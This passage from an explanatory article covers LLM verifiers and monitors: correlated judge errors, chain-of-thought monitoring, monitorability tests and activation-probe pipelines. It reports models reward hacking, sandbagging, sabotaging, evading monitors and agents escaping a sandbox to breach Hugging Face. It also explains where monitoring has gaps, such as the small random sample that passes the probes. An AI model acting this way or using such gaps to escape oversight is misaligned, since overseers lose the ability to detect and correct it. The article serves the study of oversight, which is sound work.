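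The generators' strength may explain part of this pattern. The result for other families averages over many generators, including weak ones, whose answers leave a checker more room for improvement than a strong model's own answers do. Strong reasoning models may also gain little from a second check because they already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

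### Different models, same mistakes

A checker from another company isn't fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from misleading options or mistakes in the answer key, which would lead good models to give the same answer and have it marked wrong.

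Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. This estimate rests on 400 pairs and few errors, and the plausible range for the correlation is 0.42 to 0.68.

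The errors of two copies of a Qwen judge that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model therefore reduced shared errors more than retraining the same one, but most of the judges in the study still shared some errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge. These could come from common training or from unstated conventions among the human raters, and the paper's data could not distinguish the two. If the raters did follow unstated conventions, some of the "errors" would be disagreements about the standard.

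Judges may also favour their own writing, a tendency known as self-preference. *UDA* (2025) compared the scores that models gave their own answers with the scores other judges gave them. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) looks at response style and training data as possible causes. If style is a cause, the bias might be reduced by rewriting a solution in neutral wording before a copy of the generator judges it, but this would not help if the copy shares the generator's misunderstanding.

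### Two checkers that each miss a fifth of errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of flawed solutions, and a solution passes only if both accept it. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of flawed solutions pass. If they miss exactly the same ones, 20% pass, the same as with one checker.

Real checkers fall in between. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a formula that covers the whole range. If each checker misses a share *m* of errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

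*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

The next table applies the formula to this case. The two middle correlations come from Hossain's judges, which compared pairs of responses, so those rows are only illustrations.

| Correlation | Missed by both | Missed by the second if the first has missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 20% |
| 0.21, small open models | 7.4% | 37% |
| 0.56, leading models from three companies | 13.0% | 65% |
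| 1 | 20.0% | 100% |

Even at a correlation of 0.56, the second checker removes about a third of the remaining errors, so it may well be worth running. But each additional checker removes a smaller share of the remaining errors, because errors that have passed several checks are more likely to pass another. In Han's example, half of the answers are correct, each check misses 30% of errors, and the correlation is 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that pass five of them would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% of them would be wrong, about twenty times as many.

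Adding more checks cannot remove errors that no checker in the group can detect. If these make up 5% of all errors and half of the generator's answers are correct, nearly 5% of accepted answers will be wrong however many checks they pass. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, and these figures assume that checkers never reject a correct answer. When they do, extra checks can make the accepted answers less reliable. In practice, it makes sense to vary the source of evidence, such as by running code or using another model family, before adding more checks of the same kind.

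### A weaker checker for a stronger generator

Using a weaker model as the checker can make the two models' errors more independent. In Hossain's study, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. But a weaker checker also misses more. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the independent information, yet the panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

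The strongest models have no stronger model to check them, so a developer has to use an equal or weaker one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems with known answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Part of this difference may arise because the judge and the stronger model are both Qwen models, but nearly all the judges caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger models.

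The reason seems to be that weak and strong generators make different kinds of mistakes. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which a checker can notice without solving the problem. Strong generators are more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so nothing in the written reasoning looks wrong.

Weak checkers sometimes match strong ones, but in conditions where neither helps much. With strong generators, and on very easy or very hard problems, Qwen2.5-7B improved results about as much as GPT-4o did, and the gains were at most about 10 points. The choice of checker mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where a model's ability to solve problems closely predicted its ability to judge solutions.

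These results do not show how much weaker than the generator a checker can be before it becomes useless. Pandit and colleagues suggest that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best generators. But they base this on models grading their own proofs, which does not test a weaker checker, and the weak verifiers in the same study accepted nearly everything.

Zhou's judges were general models with no special training for the task, and training can make up for some of the difference in size. For example, Qwen trained a small verifier on data that a much larger judge helped label and answer keys helped filter. The verifier became better at finding errors than that judge.

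## Can a second model catch misconduct by reading the reasoning?

A verifier checks whether a piece of work is right, while a monitor judges what the model that produced it was trying to do. If a model edits a program's tests so that they cannot fail, a verifier that runs the tests will report success, but a monitor should report misconduct. Most wrong answers are honest mistakes, but a model told in its prompt that a high score will prevent its release may answer wrongly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Deliberate and accidental errors look alike, so a monitor needs evidence beyond the answer itself, and the chain of thought is the obvious place to look for it.

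OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) tests this idea during the training of a generator in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. The generator received partly written programs and had to make all their unit tests pass. GPT-4o served as the monitor, with a simple instruction and no special training. One version of the monitor received only the generator's actions, such as code changes and commands, and another also received the chain of thought. The second version caught nearly everything the first caught, and many cases of reward hacking that the first missed.

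The generator often stated its plan. In one case, it wrote that it could skip all the tests by adding a function, and then added it. This helps explain how GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model. Weak verifiers often accept a strong generator's mistakes because they would have to solve the problem to notice them, but a monitor can recognize a plan that includes "Let's hack" without solving the problem. OpenAI expects the advantage of reading the reasoning to grow as the work gets longer, since a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code is very hard to find from the code alone.

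### Why the reasoning may omit what shaped the answer

This monitor succeeded because the generator wrote down its plan, but a language model doesn't have to. Its computation takes place in activations, the numbers that pass through the network, and the chain of thought contains only the resulting tokens. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes the process that led to the answer.

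There is some reason to expect a plan to appear in the text. Reinforcement learning favours chains of thought that lead to high rewards, so the model tends to write down whatever helps it, and if nobody grades the text, leaving things out brings no extra reward. But Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, give several reasons why the text may still be incomplete:

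- Some misconduct needs no planning. A model can falsely claim to have finished a task without reasoning about it first.
- Larger models may depend less on written reasoning, because they do more computation for each token.
- Limits on the length of the reasoning encourage a model to leave out anything that the answer doesn't require.
- Grading the final answer can indirectly change the reasoning, even if nobody grades the reasoning itself.

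A model may also give a plausible argument for an answer it chose for another reason. For example, a patient's guess may influence the model's diagnosis, while the reasoning mentions only the symptoms. Every sentence in that reasoning could be true, so a verifier checking it for errors would find none.

However, monitoring does not require complete faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing out that 2 × 2 = 4. The text omits part of the computation, but any monitor that knows the multiplication table can follow it. They care about monitorability, which also depends on the monitor, since one that can't read French can't use even perfectly faithful reasoning in French.

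### Three kinds of test

To measure monitorability, researchers need cases where they already know what the generator did. Guan and colleagues assembled 13 evaluations for this purpose. In each one, the generator performs a task, the monitor (usually GPT-5 Thinking) answers a question about what the generator did, and the researchers check that answer against what they know.

Intervention tests change one thing in the generator's prompt, for example by adding that a Stanford professor favours answer D. The generator answers many times with this hint and many times without it. If it picks D much more often with the hint, the hint must have influenced it, and the monitor should find signs of that in the reasoning. The researchers tell the monitor that the hint was present in both sets of runs, so it has to rely on what the generator wrote.

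Comparing the generator's answers with and without the hint shows the minimum share that the hint changed, but not which individual answers it changed. Suppose the generator picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. A monitor that flags at least 71% of the D answers given with the hint scores 100% for sensitivity, and one that flags 35% scores about 50%.

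Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. One problem gives the average lifetime of a muon, a short-lived particle, and asks how fast it moves if it travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three valid methods, one of which uses the Lorentz factor from the theory of relativity. A generator that gets the right answer has almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find that method in the text.

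Outcome-property tests use behaviour that can be identified from the result itself. If all the tests pass on an impossible coding task, the generator must have cheated. In other outcome-property tests, the researchers instruct the generator to carry out a harmful side task during its ordinary work and hide that instruction from the monitor.

### The g-mean² score

The researchers summarise a monitor's results with the formula

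g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of runs with the target behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of runs without it that the monitor passes.

| Monitor | True positive rate | True negative rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every run | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Misses a fifth of cases, with few false alarms | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
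| Errs once in a hundred runs of either kind | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9801 |

The score does not depend on how common misconduct is, so it can be compared across models that misbehave at different rates. By contrast, F1 for the last monitor in the table would be 0.99 if half of the runs involved misconduct but 0.66 if 1% did, even though the monitor was equally good. A developer who acts on the flags still has to consider how rare misconduct is, since half of the flags would be false alarms at the 1% rate.

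Two kinds of test need adjustments. In process tests, a generator that gives a wrong answer may have used a valid method but made an arithmetic mistake, so there are no clear negatives and the researchers set the true negative rate to 1. In intervention tests, they use the minimum standard for sensitivity. They also calculate the true negative rate separately for runs with and without the hint and take the geometric mean, so that good results in one group don't mask poor results in the other.

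### Longer reasoning, smaller models and reinforcement learning

Access to the chain of thought made a large difference here too. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did moderately well, those that saw only the chain of thought did much better, and those that saw everything generally did best. Results varied between tests and were very poor on one that measures whether a model changes its moral judgement of a personal story to please the user.

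Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. When the researchers set a model to reason for longer, its g-mean² tended to rise.

Larger models tended to be harder to monitor, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same research. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation differed by a factor of up to about 100, then used reinforcement learning to train them on the same tasks. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. However, the smaller model needed more computation for each answer and was slightly less capable than the larger model would be with that computation. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a monitorability tax. The team trained each model only once, and one did not fit the trend.

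Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs at the time, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early in both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. Monitorability largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but two runs are little evidence, and they warned that larger runs might have a different effect.

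Monitors weaker than the generator improved when they reasoned for longer, and they improved faster if they could read the chain of thought. Asking the generator a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", also helped. The generator's reasoning before its reply was more useful to the monitor than the reply alone. All the monitors came from OpenAI, so OpenAI's models may have been easier for them to read than the three models from other developers in the comparison.

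### The 2026 release and a corrected result

In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released code for calculating the score, a better filter for the intervention tests and most of the datasets. The original filter kept every question on which the hinted answer became more common with the hint. But even if a hint has no effect, the hinted answer will become more common by chance about half the time, and the monitor is then penalized for missing an influence that doesn't exist. Keeping only questions with a large measured effect is not enough, because if the same runs are used to select and score the questions, those that passed by luck will still appear to have a strong effect.

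The new filter therefore uses separate runs to choose questions and to calculate the score. Each question has 30 runs with the hint and 30 without. A program takes 18 from each set and keeps the question if the hint's effect in those runs is more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much the effect would vary by chance. If the generator picked the hinted answer in 5 of 18 runs without the hint, 12 of 18 with it would be enough, but 9 of 18 would not. The program then calculates the score from the other 12 runs in each set.

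The new filter changed an earlier finding, that monitorability on the sandbagging test seemed to fall late in a reinforcement learning run. From about step 600 onwards, fewer than 10% of the questions passed the filter, too few for a reliable score. The generator had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, and ordinary wrong answers had been lowering the monitor's score.

### Do the tests measure the right thing?

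Outside researchers who worked with the released tests have raised several objections. The most basic is that only the outcome-property tests concern misconduct directly. Intervention tests measure how well a generator reports what influenced it, and process tests measure how well it reports its steps. A model could report both accurately on ordinary questions and still leave out an act of sabotage. Guan and colleagues anticipated this objection in the original paper, arguing that as models become better behaved, they may provide too few examples of misconduct to measure, so tests of harmless behaviour are also needed. They found some correlation between the different kinds of test in current models, but OpenAI calls it an open question how well tests of harmless behaviour predict real failures.

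Filtering also makes models harder to compare. When the critics ran hint tests on three open models, no more than about a quarter of the questions in any dataset qualified, and on MATH only 3% to 5% did. Different questions qualify for different models, so two scores on the same test may be based on largely different questions. Guan and colleagues leave a test out of a comparison if one of the models provides too little data, but in the remaining tests the models may still be scored on different questions. The new filter makes each score more trustworthy but doesn't solve this problem.

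Outcome-property tests depend on correct labels, and some of the "impossible" coding tasks are possible. The limit on a program's length is the length of a reference solution divided by some factor. One reference solution had 1,317 characters, which gave a limit of 96, and an open model found a valid solution with 93. This solution still counts as cheating in the test, so a monitor that correctly passes it scores lower. Much stricter limits avoid the problem but can look like typos, and it is debatable whether a model that corrects an apparent typo has misbehaved. Guan and colleagues had found similar ambiguities in their sabotage tests and removed some of the affected cases. They leave better handling of ambiguous cases to future work.

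### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Penalising the generator during training whenever the monitor flags misconduct can make the reasoning less informative without ending the misconduct. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers put no strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought and leave its content unrestricted. If the raw text is unsuitable for users, a separate model can summarise it.

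The case for this policy is that developers need to know what their models are doing. During the 2025 test, the generator discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all the training tasks, and the team fixed the bugs that allowed them. Developers can fix such bugs only if someone notices the hacks. A monitor's failure is also hard to detect, because the monitor reports nothing both when a model behaves well and when its reasoning no longer shows the misconduct. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe monitoring as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

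Leaving the reasoning ungraded also has drawbacks. OpenAI found that light training pressure on the reasoning can make models both more capable and better behaved, so developers give up a small improvement. The policy also conflicts with process supervision, which its supporters consider safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. Other parts of training can also affect the reasoning, so developers may give up that improvement and still find that the reasoning becomes less informative.

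### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still found that models had difficulty following instructions about how to write their reasoning. This was encouraging because a model that can't control its chain of thought probably can't disguise its intentions there either.

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview describes the model's alignment as the main protection against misconduct and monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI nevertheless extended monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools, although this requires significant computation.

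OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in the standard tests, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, as did monitors that saw everything. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was more often empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at length, but it remained in some tests. In one of these, a patient's suggested diagnosis influenced Astra's answers, but the reasoning looked independent of the suggestion. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, and monitors that saw only actions and answers did better overall on Astra than on Sol.

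Astra also has far more control over its reasoning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about form, such as using only lowercase letters, 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra can also do much more without any written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can handle without it are about ten times as long, although the test problems may have appeared in its training data.

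When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded in sandbagging and some sabotage tasks. A specialised monitor that had the full record still caught nearly all the sabotage in one of the main tests. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

OpenAI stresses that its concerns rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra respects restrictions more often than Sol. But the decline in monitorability also appeared in the standard tests, which included no such instruction. The evidence for better behaviour also depends partly on monitors. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, but a model that is harder to read might receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary,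 argues that the decline therefore undermines several of the system card's results. This objection is weaker for most of the conduct in the simulation than for sandbagging, because deleting data or switching off a safeguard leaves traces in the model's actions.

The cause of the decline is disputed. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's reasoning, and that changes in architecture do not explain the greater control. It found that control increased along with the ability to work without written reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that the decline is too large for greater capability alone to explain. It points to recurrent depth, a design that allows more computation inside the network, and to training text that may contain many examples of companies monitoring chains of thought. Developers could reverse a change in design or data,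 but if capability is the main cause, later models will probably be even harder to monitor.

Later research supports parts of both explanations. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they control what they write. Base models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could give models more control over what they write. The researchers call these two measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

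A ban on grading the chain of thought is therefore unlikely to preserve monitorability by itself. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026), a legal commentary, takes the firmer position that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

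### Reading activations instead of text

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the generator's activations instead of its text. Developers train it on activations from known examples of some behaviour and from ordinary work, and it then estimates how likely that behaviour is in a new case. A probe adds very little computation because the generator has already computed the activations, while a text monitor has to read the whole record and often reason about it. A probe can also work when the chain of thought is short or empty. But it outputs only a number, so people can't learn from it what the generator was planning, and it may miss kinds of misconduct missing from its training examples.

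OpenAI now combines probes with a language model that reads the reasoning. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the monitoring system, which the company presented in October 2026. Probes screen the activity first and are set to miss as little as possible, even if that causes some false alarms. The language model then reads the reasoning and tool use in the flagged cases and in a random 5% of the rest. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened.

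If the probes flag 2% of all activity, the language model has to read about 7% of it, which is the flagged 2% plus 5% of the remaining 98%. This greatly reduces how much the language model reads, but an act that the probes miss has only a 5% chance of reaching it. OpenAI doesn't take this risk with its largest reinforcement learning runs or its internal coding work, which go straight to the language model.

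Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested its new system on the records of a July 2026 incident, in which its agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In this replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI knew what the system had to catch, so this is weaker evidence than a live case. The article also reports that in September, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. If that run also skipped the probes, the text monitor caught the breach without them.

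*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also developed systems that use probes first and a language model for suspicious cases. Anthropic's probes read every layer of the network and judge a user's request together with the response. Google DeepMind's probes read a single middle layer and judge only the request. These systems detect people misusing a model, for example to plan a cyberattack, rather than misconduct by the model itself, so they don't show whether probes stay accurate when reinforcement learning changes the network they read.
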